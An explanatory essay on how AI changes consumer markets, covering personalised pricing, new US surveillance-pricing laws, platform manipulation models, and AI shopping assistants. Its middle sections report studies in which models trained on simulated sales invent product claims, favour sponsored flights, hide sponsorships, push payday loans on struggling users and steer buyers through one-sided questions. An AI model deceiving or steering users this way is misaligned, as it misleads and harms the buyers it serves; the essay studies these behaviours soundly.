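Suppose two shops stand at opposite ends of a mile-long street, with shoppers living evenly along it. Walking costs a shopper the equivalent of $10 a mile, and the shops have no costs. If each shop must charge everyone the same price, both charge $10 in equilibrium. If both shops can instead see where each shopper lives and quote her a personal price, they compete for each shopper separately. For a shopper who lives 0.2 miles from the first shop, walking there costs $2 and walking to the second costs $8. The second shop would cut its price to zero to win her, so the first can charge her no more than $6. A shopper in the middle of the street pays almost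 nothing, and only those who live next door to a shop still pay $10. The average price falls to $5.

Distance in this example can stand for taste, such as preferring one brand of running shoe. Each shop would like to be the only one with the data, but when both have it, they compete for every customer and lose half their profit. So the result favours buyers only where rivals know them about equally well. A grocery chain with a 62-page profile of a customer knows her much better than a shop she has never visited. Buyers also have to be willing to switch, and someone who looks at only one shop is in the same position as the buyers in the six-buyer example.

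Buyers might also gain by choosing what sellers learn about them. S. Nageeb Ali, Greg Lewis and Shoshana Vasserman analyze this in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (2023). Suppose a single seller faces buyers whose willingness to pay is spread evenly from $0 to $100. If it sets one price for everyone, it charges $50 and half of them buy. Averaged over everyone, profit is $25 and consumer surplus is $12.50.

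Now suppose buyers can prove that their willingness to pay lies within some range, without revealing the exact figure. Those willing to pay between $25 and $50 prove that they are in that range, and the seller offers them a price of $25. A price of $26 would bring in an extra dollar from most of them but lose one in 25 of these sales, leaving the seller slightly worse off on average. Buyers between $12.50 and $25 can do the same and pay $12.50, and the pattern continues for lower ranges. Those above $50 still pay $50, because they can't prove that they belong in a lower range. Everyone now buys, and nobody pays more than before. Consumer surplus rises to $16.67 and profit to $33.33.

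What buyers gain from disclosure depends on the form of the proof. If buyers can only reveal their exact willingness to pay or say nothing, a single seller charges anyone who reveals it the full amount, so disclosure gains buyers nothing. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman find that even this simple disclosure can help when sellers compete, because a buyer can use it to make sellers bid against each other.

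This is hard to apply to real markets because it requires buyers to control what the seller knows. A seller that can buy their browsing history doesn't need to wait for them to prove anything. Loyalty schemes come closest to voluntary disclosure, since customers get discounts for joining. But Sam Levine, who used to run the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection bureau, told Dayen that the schemes tax people who withhold their data and manipulate those who hand it over.

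### What US law allows

State legislatures have started to restrict personalised pricing, which its critics call surveillance pricing. A review by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, FPF's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), counted over 100 state and federal bills on pricing from data in the first seven months or so of 2026. Three states enacted broad laws in that time:

| State | Sellers and goods covered | What the law bars | Who can enforce it | In force from |
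|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Food shops of at least 15,000 square feet and delivery services, for food exempt from sales tax | Using personal data to charge more | Attorney general, after giving the business 45 days to fix the problem | October 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut | All retailers, and delivery services for food shops and restaurants | Customised prices based on personal data, except certain discounts | Attorney general | February 1, 2027 |
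| New Jersey | Anyone who sells groceries, including cleaning products and pet food | Automated prices that vary with personal data, whether higher or lower | Attorney general and customers, who can sue for triple damages | August 1, 2027 |

Connecticut also requires many other businesses to tell online customers when they have used personal data to raise a price. Since 2025, New York has required a similar notice: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Dayen reports that a federal judge dismissed the National Retail Federation's challenge to the New York requirement. Shoppers who read the notice learn that the seller has personalised the price, but not whether they are paying more or less than other people.

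The hardest question in drafting these laws is how to treat discounts. In *Limits on Surveillance Pricing*, the law firm Steptoe defends sending a coupon to someone who hasn't bought a product for several months. If the coupon works, it creates a sale that would not otherwise have happened, and both sides gain. In the six-buyer example, a coupon would lead to sales to the $1 buyers, who go without when everyone must pay $2.

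But a seller can get the worst outcome for buyers with coupons alone. It can set a list price of $3, then send a $1 coupon to buyers who would pay only $2 and a $2 coupon to those who would pay only $1. Everyone pays the most they are willing to pay, and nobody pays more than the list price. A law that bars personal surcharges but permits personal discounts does little to stop this. Maryland's law allows promotional offers and other temporary discounts, and Connecticut's allows discounts to attract or win back a customer if the shop posts the terms prominently. New Jersey's law is stricter, because a discount must have public conditions that apply uniformly to a broad group or come from a loyalty programme that customers choose to join. As a result, some shoppers lose coupons that would have helped them.

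In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a more general ban, the One Fair Price Act. It would stop companies from setting prices with data traceable to a person or device, such as income or browsing history, as Godoy (2026) reports in *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*. Loyalty discounts and discounts for groups such as teachers would remain legal. The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, argues that the wording would also outlaw some other discounts, and in November it began a six-figure campaign against the bill. The state attorney general's office, which helped write the bill, disputes that reading, according to Clark (2026) in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*. As of November 19, Governor Kathy Hochul had not decided whether to sign it. On December 1, Bolt (2026) reported in *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could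 limit discounts; Business Council urges veto* that the council was still pressing her to reject it.

New York City may act first on surveillance pricing. Its council approved a ban on November 12, as Tissera (2026) reported in *Julie Menin's surveillance pricing ban passes the council*. The bill as introduced covered any business that sells in the city, online or in person. Both houses of California's legislature also passed a ban, but it missed the midnight deadline for a final vote on the last day of the session, according to Gizmodo's *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*.

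Enforcement will be difficult even where the laws are clear. FPF notes that it is uncertain how a New Jersey court would calculate a customer's loss. The court would need to know what the shop would have charged without the data, and ZipRecruiter's experience suggests that this price could be higher than what most people actually paid.

### Products that look better than they are

Sellers can use personalised prices to charge people more for things they want. With enough data, sellers could also get people to buy things they would not want if they knew more about them. Acemoglu and colleagues built a model to find out when a platform's superior knowledge helps its users and when it harms them.

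In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time and sets a price. Each product is either good or bad, and the user can find out which only by using it. A good product never shows a fault, but a bad one shows an unmistakable fault after a while, unless it is "glossy", meaning that its faults are temporarily hidden. A glossy product may look attractive, or its costs may arrive late, as they do with some credit cards and subscriptions.

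Before AI, neither side knows which products are glossy. With AI, the platform knows, because it has seen how similar customers reacted. Users behave sensibly except that they don't realise what the platform knows, so they never ask why it is offering them this product and not another.

An example with invented numbers shows how the platform can use this. Say a website sells four skin creams by monthly subscription. Two of them work. The third is useless, and anyone who tries it will notice within a month. The fourth is just as useless, but it gives the skin a pleasant glow that hides this. Users know that the four creams fit this description but can't tell which is which.

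If the website can't tell the creams apart either, it has to pick one at random, and the user has a 50% chance of getting one that works. If it can identify the glowing cream, it could leave that one out, which would raise the user's chance to two in three. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the helpfulness effect.

The website could instead recommend the glowing cream. After a month without bad news, the user rules out the cream that would have proved useless at once. Two of the three remaining possibilities work, so the user's confidence that the cream works rises from 50% to 67%. The manipulation effect is that the user, reasoning correctly from what they have seen, becomes willing to pay more for a cream that the website knows is useless.

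The website's most profitable recommendation depends on how long the glow lasts. If it fades within weeks, users cancel as quickly as they would with any other useless cream, and the website earns more by recommending something else. If it lasts for years, the website recommends the glowing cream first, because that cream keeps all its customers for years, while each of the other three has a one-in-three chance of losing its customer after the first month. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally. When gloss fades quickly, the platform and its users both gain from the information AI gives the platform. When it lasts long enough, the platform still gains, but users end up worse off than if the platform had known nothing.

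A wider choice of products makes the harm worse. If one product in four is glossy, a platform with two products has a 44% chance of having at least one glossy product to push. With ten products, far fewer than online marketplaces offer, the chance is 94%.

As a rough guide, buyers should worry more the longer a product's gloss takes to fade. Diners can tell the same evening that a restaurant meal was bad, so a platform gains little by recommending it. With credence goods such as car repairs or food supplements, buyers may never find out that what they bought was bad, so the gloss may never fade.

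The harmful result depends heavily on users not asking why they are seeing a product. Users who understood the platform's position would discount its recommendations, making it less profitable to push glossy products. People may well make this mistake with a new technology, but it is less clear that they would keep making it for decades. The model also leaves out rival platforms, which could win users by excluding glossy products, and reviewers, who could warn users about them. A rival would help only if users could tell which platform was honest, and gloss makes that harder.

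### Training software to sell

The platform in that model knows it is promoting a bad product. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked at whether AI might start to mislead customers when asked only to improve sales. This is an alignment problem for the seller, which could want honest advertising and still get software that makes things up.

El and Zou started with two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, each with about eight billion parameters. A model wrote two sales pitches for an electronics product based on its Amazon description. Twenty customers, simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and each given a different biography, then read both pitches, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the pitch with the most votes, and repeated this over 1,024 products. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict the customers'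 comments, so that it could learn what had persuaded them.

El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, despite instructions to the model to stay truthful. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description included no reference to silicone. They see a race to the bottom, in which each seller must train its software this way or lose customers to sellers that do.

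"Sales" here means votes from simulated customers. The trained Llama model's pitches beat the untrained model's in 56.3% of direct comparisons, where 50% would have been a tie. The 14.0% figure comes from the other version of the training, which had a slightly lower win rate. It is the relative increase in the share of pitches that misrepresented the product, which rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches per thousand. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it found the same rate of misrepresentation before and after training.

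The full results support the claim more strongly than those two numbers do. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading pitches from the Llama model rose from 2.44% to 3.58% in the second version of the training. The average rate of misrepresentation rose in all eight combinations of model, training version and customer type, although several of the increases were small enough to be noise.

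It is less clear that the deception sold the products. With the original set of customers, the first version of the training raised the Qwen model's rate of misleading pitches by more than half, from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its win rate barely changed. The model may have learned a livelier style and invented details to fit it. If so, a company could remove the false claims without losing many sales, and would have less to fear from a competitor that kept them.

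Simulated customers are also a poor stand-in for a market. They never receive the watch case, so they can't return it, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. El and Zou showed pairs of pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This is close to the result with simulated customers, so the gain in persuasiveness seems to be real. But these people weren't spending their own money or receiving the products either. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers could use outside knowledge to catch and punish invented claims.

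Sellers already have the data to run this kind of training on actual purchases. El and Zou found that OpenAI's service blocked training a model on election material, but they know of no comparable barrier for sales. A careful retailer could discourage some false claims by subtracting returns and complaints from its sales figures before training on them, but the software would still learn to make false claims that customers never discover.

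## The case that the company running the assistant gains most

A shopper who distrusts the seller's software can turn to an AI assistant, but the company that runs the assistant can charge the shopper for the help, the seller for the sale, or both. If enough people shop this way, sellers could lose much of their advantage without buyers gaining it, because the company running the assistant decides which products a shopper hears about.

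Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, compares shoppers who search Amazon themselves with those who send an agent. Shoppers who search themselves see sponsored and ordinary listings mixed together and can scroll past the adverts. An agent returns only a short list, and the shopper can't tell whether anyone paid for a place on it.

Another of Manchon's examples is Uber, which sets both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay. Researchers at Oxford University and the nonprofit Worker Info Exchange analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more per trip, while drivers' hourly earnings before costs, adjusted for inflation, fell from over £22 to just over £19. Uber's share of fares rose from around 25% to 29%. Uber said it did not recognise the figures, and a before-and-after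 comparison can't rule out other causes. But a company that sees both sides of every trade can take more from each when neither knows the other's price.

How far assistants could do the same depends partly on which platforms give them access. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild draws on *The Agentic Economy*, a 2025 paper he wrote with colleagues. They expect consumers to have assistants that deal directly with businesses' agents. That would weaken today's big platforms, which are powerful partly because they are the easiest place for buyers and sellers to reach each other. Platforms can prevent this by blocking outside agents from communicating with those inside, and Rothschild thinks they would then keep taking a disproportionate share of the gains.

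Open access would not determine who profits from the assistant, though. Shahidi and colleagues note that if making a good agent requires owning the underlying AI model, the market for agents will probably be as concentrated as the market for models. Shoppers could then escape Amazon's control but have only a handful of AI companies to choose from.

### When the owner would recommend the worse product

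Steering means directing a buyer to an option because it pays the adviser or platform, not because it suits the buyer. Suppose two products have the same price and a buyer values A at 10 and B at 8, but B's seller pays the assistant's owner 3 for each sale. Recommending B leaves the buyer 2 worse off and earns the owner 3. An owner who never expected to see the buyer again would recommend B even if the payment were a penny.

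Now suppose she may come back. Let d be the chance that she notices the bias and leaves for good, and let V be what the owner expects to earn from her later if she stays. The owner gains 3 now and risks losing V, so it recommends B when

3 > d × V

If V is 20, the owner steers her unless the chance of losing her is at least 15%.

V depends on how the owner makes money. Suppose the buyer pays a subscription that works out to f per purchase, and after each purchase there is a 90% chance that she will make another. On average she makes nine more, so an honest owner expects to earn another 9f from her. Steering is profitable if d is less than 3/(9f).

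| Fee per purchase | Future fees at risk | Owner recommends B if the chance of losing her is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | anything at all |
| 1 | 9 | below 33% |
| 2 | 18 | below 17% |
| 5 | 45 | below 7% |

With no fee and no other income, an honest owner earns nothing from her and so has nothing to lose.

A subscription gives the owner a reason to be honest, but the buyer won't pay more for honesty than it is worth to her. If her alternative is a free assistant that always recommends B, an honest one is worth 2 more per purchase. A fee of 2 keeps the owner honest only if steering her carries at least a one in six chance of losing her as a subscriber. If she is less likely than that to notice the bias and leave, no fee she would accept is high enough to keep the owner honest. A subscription is more likely to work for a general-purpose assistant, because people who also use it for their work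 have more reason to subscribe, and an owner that lost them would lose the income from that work as well as from shopping.

A free assistant isn't necessarily biased. If the owner earned 2 from an advert at each visit, whatever the buyer bought, it would have as much reason to keep her as if it charged a fee of 2. The owner is tempted to favour B because B's seller pays more than A's. If both sellers paid 3, it would have no reason to prefer B.

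Sellers might bring this about by outbidding each other. If each makes a profit of 5 on a sale, A's seller can offer more than 3 to win the buyer back, and the payment can rise to nearly 5. The buyer may then get A, but most of the sellers' profit has gone to the company running the assistant. Sellers who can't reach buyers any other way will try to recover the payment by raising their prices. So the company can gain most from AI shopping even if its assistant never recommends a bad product.

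Economists worked out much of this for human salespeople and advisers. In *Paying for Prominence* (2011), Mark Armstrong and Jidong Zhou show that a salesman on commission promotes whatever pays him most, and that uninformed customers end up with the more expensive product. Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani are less hostile to commissions in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012), because a seller with low costs can afford to pay higher ones. If B's seller can afford the 3 because B costs 3 less to make, recommending B loses the buyer 2 but saves 3 in production, a net gain of 1 for the economy. Capping commissions or forcing advisers to disclose them could eliminate that gain. But the buyer still loses 2 unless competition lowers B's price.

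### Whose instructions the software follows

In that example the owner picks the product, but in a real assistant a language model picks it, under instructions from several parties. The developer trains the model. The company that deploys it, such as a travel site, writes a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model reads before the user's first message and that the user normally never sees. Advertisers pay the travel site, and the user asks for a flight.

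The company running an assistant and the person using it want different things, so calling the assistant "aligned" means little without saying with whom. Researchers have proposed training models to follow the company's system prompt over the user's requests when the two conflict. A travel site needs something like this, or customers could talk its chatbot into giving them discounts. But the same ranking lets the site instruct the assistant to act against the customer's interests.

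*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants for a travel site. The system prompt encouraged but did not require the models to favour sponsoring airlines. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one for about half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users whose messages suggested a well-paid job, and 49% of the time to those who seemed poorer.

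Instructing the models to be fair did not reliably help. When the system prompt told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, the rate at which they recommended the sponsored flight often exceeded 90%. Most other models moved in the direction they were told, but many still did not put the customer first.

In another experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor and wanted to book. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, so a check for false claims would have passed every reply. But models that brought up a sponsored alternative failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever praised the sponsored flight above the one the user wanted, yet it left out the sponsorship about 98% of the time.

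The models in this test were about a year old or more by December 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. They are also hard to measure precisely. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. Three AI judges then read the same replies from the open-weight models. One counted 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, another 65% and the third 71%.

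In their tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. So the model was not maximising the site's income, unlike the owner in the example. It followed the site's hint to recommend sponsored fares, but mostly stopped when the user couldn't afford them. A company that wanted more income could train its model on commissions earned, much as El and Zou trained theirs on sales.

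Users could easily protect themselves in this test. When Maier and colleagues added a sentence asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations from the open-weight models fell from 47% to 1%. Most of the drop probably came from the price instruction rather than the table in the paper's title, because telling the models to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, with no table, cut the rate to 2.4%. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser left the rate at 20%. A price rule works for two similar flights, but it won't help someone choose a sofa, or help people who don't know they need it. When the sponsors were payday lenders, the two OpenAI models promoted payday loans to a user in financial trouble in all 200 trials.

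An assistant can also steer a buyer before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones. They have the same battery life, but the sponsored pair is more comfortable and the other pair is much better on a third feature. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" The buyer truthfully answers comfort and gets the sponsored pair, even if she cares three times as much about the third feature. The software that makes the final choice doesn't need to know who the sponsor is.

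In Li's tests with simulated buyers, one-sided questions like this raised the share choosing the sponsored product from 40% to 70%. An AI judge reviewed 20 of these conversations and found every final recommendation consistent with what the buyer had said, though it marked down the questions for leaving things out. But the assistant asked such questions only when Li told it to. When he just mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product, it asked fair questions and no choices changed. Companies have also tried to sell questions in real products. Perplexity, an AI search company, had "Sponsored Follow-Up Questions", which it has reportedly phased out, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

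Models can favour their developers without being instructed to. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that in word-association tests, models overwhelmingly linked good qualities to their own names, companies and chief executives. Word associations may not carry over into advice, but Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found something similar when he asked 102 models for recommendations. Anthropic's models named Claude as the AI assistant to use in 92% of their answers, while other developers' models named it in 15%. The favouritism did not extend to developers' other products. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and its Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did. If developers were already tilting their models towards their own products, it would probably show in Google's.

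### How assistants earn their money

In February 2026, OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT to people on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription. The adverts are labelled and appear below the answer, and OpenAI says they do not influence what ChatGPT writes, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch*. At launch, free users could turn the adverts off if they accepted fewer messages a day.

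OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that by August 31 its adverts were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. It also earns from subscriptions, business customers and developers who pay by usage. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company has told investors to expect $2.5 billion from adverts in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, though the 2030 figure assumes 2.75 billion weekly users.

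If OpenAI keeps adverts and answers apart, its advertising income works mostly like the fee in the example and gives it a reason to keep users happy. But the separation is only partial, because many advertisers pay per click or use bidding aimed at results, as Axios (2026) reported. An answer that settles the user's question leaves less reason to click on the advert underneath, so OpenAI would earn more from slightly less complete answers. Nobody has shown that OpenAI acts on this incentive.

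Meta has less need to put adverts in the conversation. It uses what people say to its AI features to choose the adverts they see across its apps, so those adverts could cover the cost of an assistant such as Muse even if the assistant showed none itself. Companies could also earn a commission on each sale made through agents that buy things, like Muse and OpenAI's Dots. This is the riskiest arrangement for buyers if the commission varies by product.

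Amazon earns money from sales and from sellers' adverts, which bring in more than $60 billion. In *Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?*, Rock cites research he did with colleagues on how this affects Amazon's search results. A quarter of the products on the first page were adverts, and the sponsored products that people clicked most were often 17% more expensive than the ordinary results and a third less relevant. Shoppers click 14 times on average before they buy. An assistant that found the right product in two clicks would save them trouble but lose Amazon a good deal of advertising revenue.

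Amazon credits its Rufus assistant with $10 billion in extra sales and says that customers who use it are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. As with Adobe's figures, some of those customers had presumably already decided to buy. Rock predicts that chatbots will get worse as investors demand profits, just as he thinks Google's search results did, and that today's may be the best we ever get.

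Advertising may raise the price even for people who pay to avoid it. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a single AI company that sells several plans, some with adverts. Advertising lets the company offer a useful service to people who would otherwise get nothing. But it also makes the middle plans worse, which gives people on the best plan less reason to switch to a cheaper one, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service. In some versions of the model, consumers as a group do best when advertising is limited but not banned. A company with strong rivals would find it harder to raise the price.

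*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". It advises companies to train agents to disclose their incentives and affiliations, and says that misleading or pressuring people in ways that harm them probably breaks existing law. Whether the law should also require loyalty is a separate question.

### Whether rivalry would keep assistants honest

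The usual reply is that an assistant caught steering buyers will lose them to one that doesn't. Some evidence suggests that assistants start out on the buyer's side. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) points out that a general assistant comparing several brands has no stake in which merchant makes the sale, and argues that a shop that wants a salesperson should build its own agent and say clearly what it is for. But the paper describes an assistant whose owner takes no money from merchants for recommendations, and the worry is that owners will start to.

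A better argument is that the owner risks losing many customers at once. In the example above, each buyer has to discover the bias alone. But if a single researcher or disgruntled employee could prove it in public, millions of people might leave, and even a small chance of that could outweigh the commissions. Maier and colleagues also expect price-comparison services to limit what assistants can get away with, as they did for air fares. Those services would catch an assistant recommending the same flight at twice the price, but they would be less useful against one that recommends a product worth 8 over one worth 10 at the same price.

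People must also find it easy to leave. In the example, a buyer with nine purchases ahead of her loses 18 in total by staying with an assistant that always recommends B. If the time and trouble of switching are worth more than 18 to her, she stays even though she knows about the bias. The CMA is concerned that people may be unable to take their data, their preferences or the agent's memory of them to a competitor. An assistant that has spent three years learning someone's shoe size, allergies and taste in furniture is hard to replace, so the company running it can steer that person a little without losing them.

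She would also need a better assistant to switch to. But B's seller can pay every assistant's owner 3, so each owner would face the same temptation. The theorem by Collina and colleagues would then offer her little protection, because the owners' biases would not cancel out.

Even buyers who are free to leave an assistant must first notice that it is steering them. The assistant in Li's tests moved the sponsored share from 40% to 70%. A buyer who knew which product was sponsored each time would need about 20 similar purchases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few people buy products such as headphones that often. An outside tester can run thousands of trials in a day, but needs to know who is paying whom and may not be treated like an ordinary customer.

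Asking a second assistant is easier, and takes very little effort for someone who only wants advice. It will expose a bias that one company has and another doesn't, but it may miss one they share, and the models Parikh tested shared a good deal. When he asked them to name a running shoe brand, most named Nike, but when he asked for a recommendation and then which one they would pick, the most common choice was Brooks. The top brand changed in this way for 26 of 42 kinds of product, and models from different companies tended to settle on the same new brand. Nobody seems to have paid for that, but a buyer who got the same answer from three assistants could easily take it for independent confirmation. Someone who has handed the whole purchase to an assistant is less likely to ask a second one, since they used the first to avoid that work.

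## What an AI can and cannot check for a buyer

Even an AI assistant that nobody pays to steer the buyer can check only the information it has access to. It can read faster than a person, but that may not do much to verify a seller's claim. A lot depends on where the evidence for the claim is kept.

### Documents, records and the goods themselves

In *The Influence of AI on Content Moderation and Communication* (2023), the economist Tom Cunningham distinguishes between internal and external properties of a message. Internal properties, such as whether a joke is funny, depend only on the message's content, while external properties, such as whether a headline is true or who sent an email, depend on outside facts. Cunningham expects AI to judge internal properties very well even when cheats have the same software, because a more accurate checker leaves them fewer mistakes to exploit. He expects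 cheats to keep the advantage on external properties, because a forger can keep adjusting a fake until nothing in it reveals that it is fake.

An AI can answer many of a buyer's questions from a document alone, such as whether a phone contract lets the price rise halfway through or whether the items on a bill add up to the total. Other questions require outside records, such as whether another shop is cheaper, whether the maker has recalled a car or whether a previous owner crashed it. Finding a hidden crack in the engine takes a mechanic or a few months of driving.

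These differences do not match the division into search, experience and credence goods. Small print is a search feature in principle, since buyers could read it before they sign, but in practice most people learn about a fee when they have to pay it. Software that reads the contract for them can reveal the fee before they sign, and outside records can let them check credence features, which they would otherwise take on faith. Durability mostly remains an experience feature, unless earlier buyers have reported on it.

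Economists who study credence goods distinguish overcharging (billing for more than the expert did), overtreatment (doing more than the customer needed) and undertreatment (doing too little to solve the problem). If a garage bills for new brake pads, software can compare the invoice with the quote and the labour hours with the manufacturer's standard time, but someone has to look at the car to see whether the pads are new. To judge whether the car needed them, someone has to look at the old pads, and if the mechanic has thrown them away, there may be no way to tell.

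Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will start to come with a checklist of properties that several AI models have verified. An insurer's decision, for example, might carry a mark showing that it is consistent with close precedents. Sellers could attach such a checklist to an advert, but an advert can pass a fact check and still mislead. As Cunningham noted in the 2023 essay, so many claims are true that it is easy to collect a set that gives a false impression. An advert may truthfully list a car's new tyres, new battery and clean interior but leave out the gearbox. To notice the omission, an assistant needs information from outside the advert about what usually goes wrong with that model of car.

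Where software can check offers cheaply, it also makes a wider search worthwhile. Cunningham sketches this with a standard search model, and an example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose one offer in ten would leave a buyer $100 better off and the rest $100 worse off, so she has to check an offer before accepting it. If she has one offer and a check costs $8, she gains $2 on average. Cutting the cost to $2 raises her average gain to $8, and having ten offers instead of one raises it to $13. Both changes together raise it to $52.

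### Complaints, bills and denied claims

The largest field study of consumers using AI against companies, *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026), analysed 1,134,512 complaints that Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, between March 2015 and March 2024. It used a commercial detector to find complaints probably written with AI, and counted only those with a score of at least 99%. Their share was close to zero until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and reached 9.8% by March 2024. In an earlier version of the study with the same title (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2023), a second detector agreed with the first 94.1% of the time.

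After ChatGPT's release, companies granted relief (money or another remedy) in 49.3% of the complaints that were probably AI-written and 39.9% of those that were probably not. People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so Shin and colleagues also used differences between postal areas. People used AI more in areas with better internet access and in areas where more residents spoke another language at home. Companies had no obvious reason to base their decisions on either factor, and before ChatGPT neither predicted who got relief. Using these differences, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 4.9 to 8.9, or about one extra success for every 14 or 15 complaints.

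AI seems to have achieved this through better wording. In three experiments, 1,010 people, most of whom had worked in finance, read complaints and rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to compensate the writer. ChatGPT had edited some of the complaints for style without changing the facts. The edited versions scored about 0.3 points higher in two experiments and 0.17 higher in a third that kept the lengths equal. Shin and colleagues also find that AI appealed most to people who would otherwise have had worse odds of compensation, so it helped those at a disadvantage. But it gave them a capability that companies already had, and no new information about their bank.

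The gain may also fade. In one of Cunningham's models, a reader sees only the sum of a document's quality and its polish. That sum is a useful guide to quality as long as the two tend to go together. Once AI gives everyone polish, the reader learns less from the document and relies more on something else, such as the writer's reputation. A bank that adapted this way would stop rewarding well-written complaints, and a clumsy complaint from somebody without AI might do worse than before. The complaints data end too early to show whether banks have adapted.

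In *Using AI to write complaint letters?*, Couch-Friedman (2026) argues that travellers who use AI to complain to airlines, hotels and cruise lines get poor results. She is an ombudsman columnist who takes on cases that travellers have failed to resolve themselves, so she sees many of the failures and few of the successes.

Checking medical bills is closer to what optimists have in mind, although the best-known case is one anecdote that nobody has independently verified. *How This Family Reduces Hospital Bill By Over 83% Using AI Chatbot* (Kanchwala, 2025) retells an American family's account of getting a dead relative's bill cut from $195,000 to $33,000. Anthropic's chatbot Claude found that the hospital had charged for a master procedure and again for its components. That may have added around $100,000 that Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, would normally refuse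 to pay.

Claude needed only the bill and the billing rules to find the duplicates, but the family had trouble getting the bill. An Arm and Leg's *I'm getting cautiously AI curious* reports that, according to the man who fought the charges, the hospital took months to hand over an itemised version with billing codes. Human experts face the same obstacle. KFF Health News' *A Billing Expert Saved Big After Finding an Incorrect Charge* describes a professional who got her own family's bill reduced and who advises asking for the standard codes early, because hospitals often use internal ones. Billing codes also don't show whether the patient needed the procedure.

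Insurance denials also depend largely on documents, such as the policy and the patient's medical records. WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials* reports that Claimable charges $50 for an AI-written appeal and reports a 75% success rate. IntuitionLabs' *AI prior authorization appeals templates* quotes Claimable as saying the rate is over 80%, and gives 70% to 75% for Counterforce Health, a nonprofit that charges nothing. IntuitionLabs warns that these are marketing claims. The figures also lack a comparison group. Patients with strong cases may be the most likely to appeal, and many might have won with letters they wrote themselves.

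AI may matter more by increasing the number of appeals. Claimable says that patients file fewer than a million a year against 850 million denials. Someone with an even chance of recovering $300 might not spend ten hours on an appeal, but might well spend $50 and a few minutes. The tools also use information that a patient lacks. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*, Counterforce bases each letter on the patient's policy and on a record of appeals that have succeeded.

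### Dealing with experts

Software can read a bill or a policy. It has a harder time helping customers of a mechanic or a doctor, because the same person diagnoses the problem and sells the solution. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested this kind of market in a standard laboratory game, with copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing both the experts and the customers.

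Each market has four experts and four customers. A customer's problem is equally likely to be big or small, and only the expert can tell which. The cheap treatment costs the expert $2 and fixes only small problems, while the expensive one costs $6 and fixes both. A solved problem is worth $10 to the customer, and a customer who stays away gets $1.60. Experts post a price for each treatment, and customers who go to an expert must accept the treatment the expert chooses.

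In one version, customers can see which treatment they received, so the expert must charge the price listed for it. A careful customer can then work out the expert's incentives from the price list. An expert who charges $3 and $7 makes $1 on either treatment and gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. An expert who charges $4 and $7 makes $2 on the cheap treatment and $1 on the expensive one, and so earns more by giving everyone the cheap one. Customers would then pay $4 for an even chance of a solution worth $10, and would do better to stay away.

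GPT-5.1 did not reason like this as a customer. Experts with no stated goal charged about $4 and $7, and every customer went to one of them. Erlei and Meub conclude that the AI customers looked mainly at whether prices were low. Experts cheated widely both when they had no stated goal and when they were told to maximise their own income.

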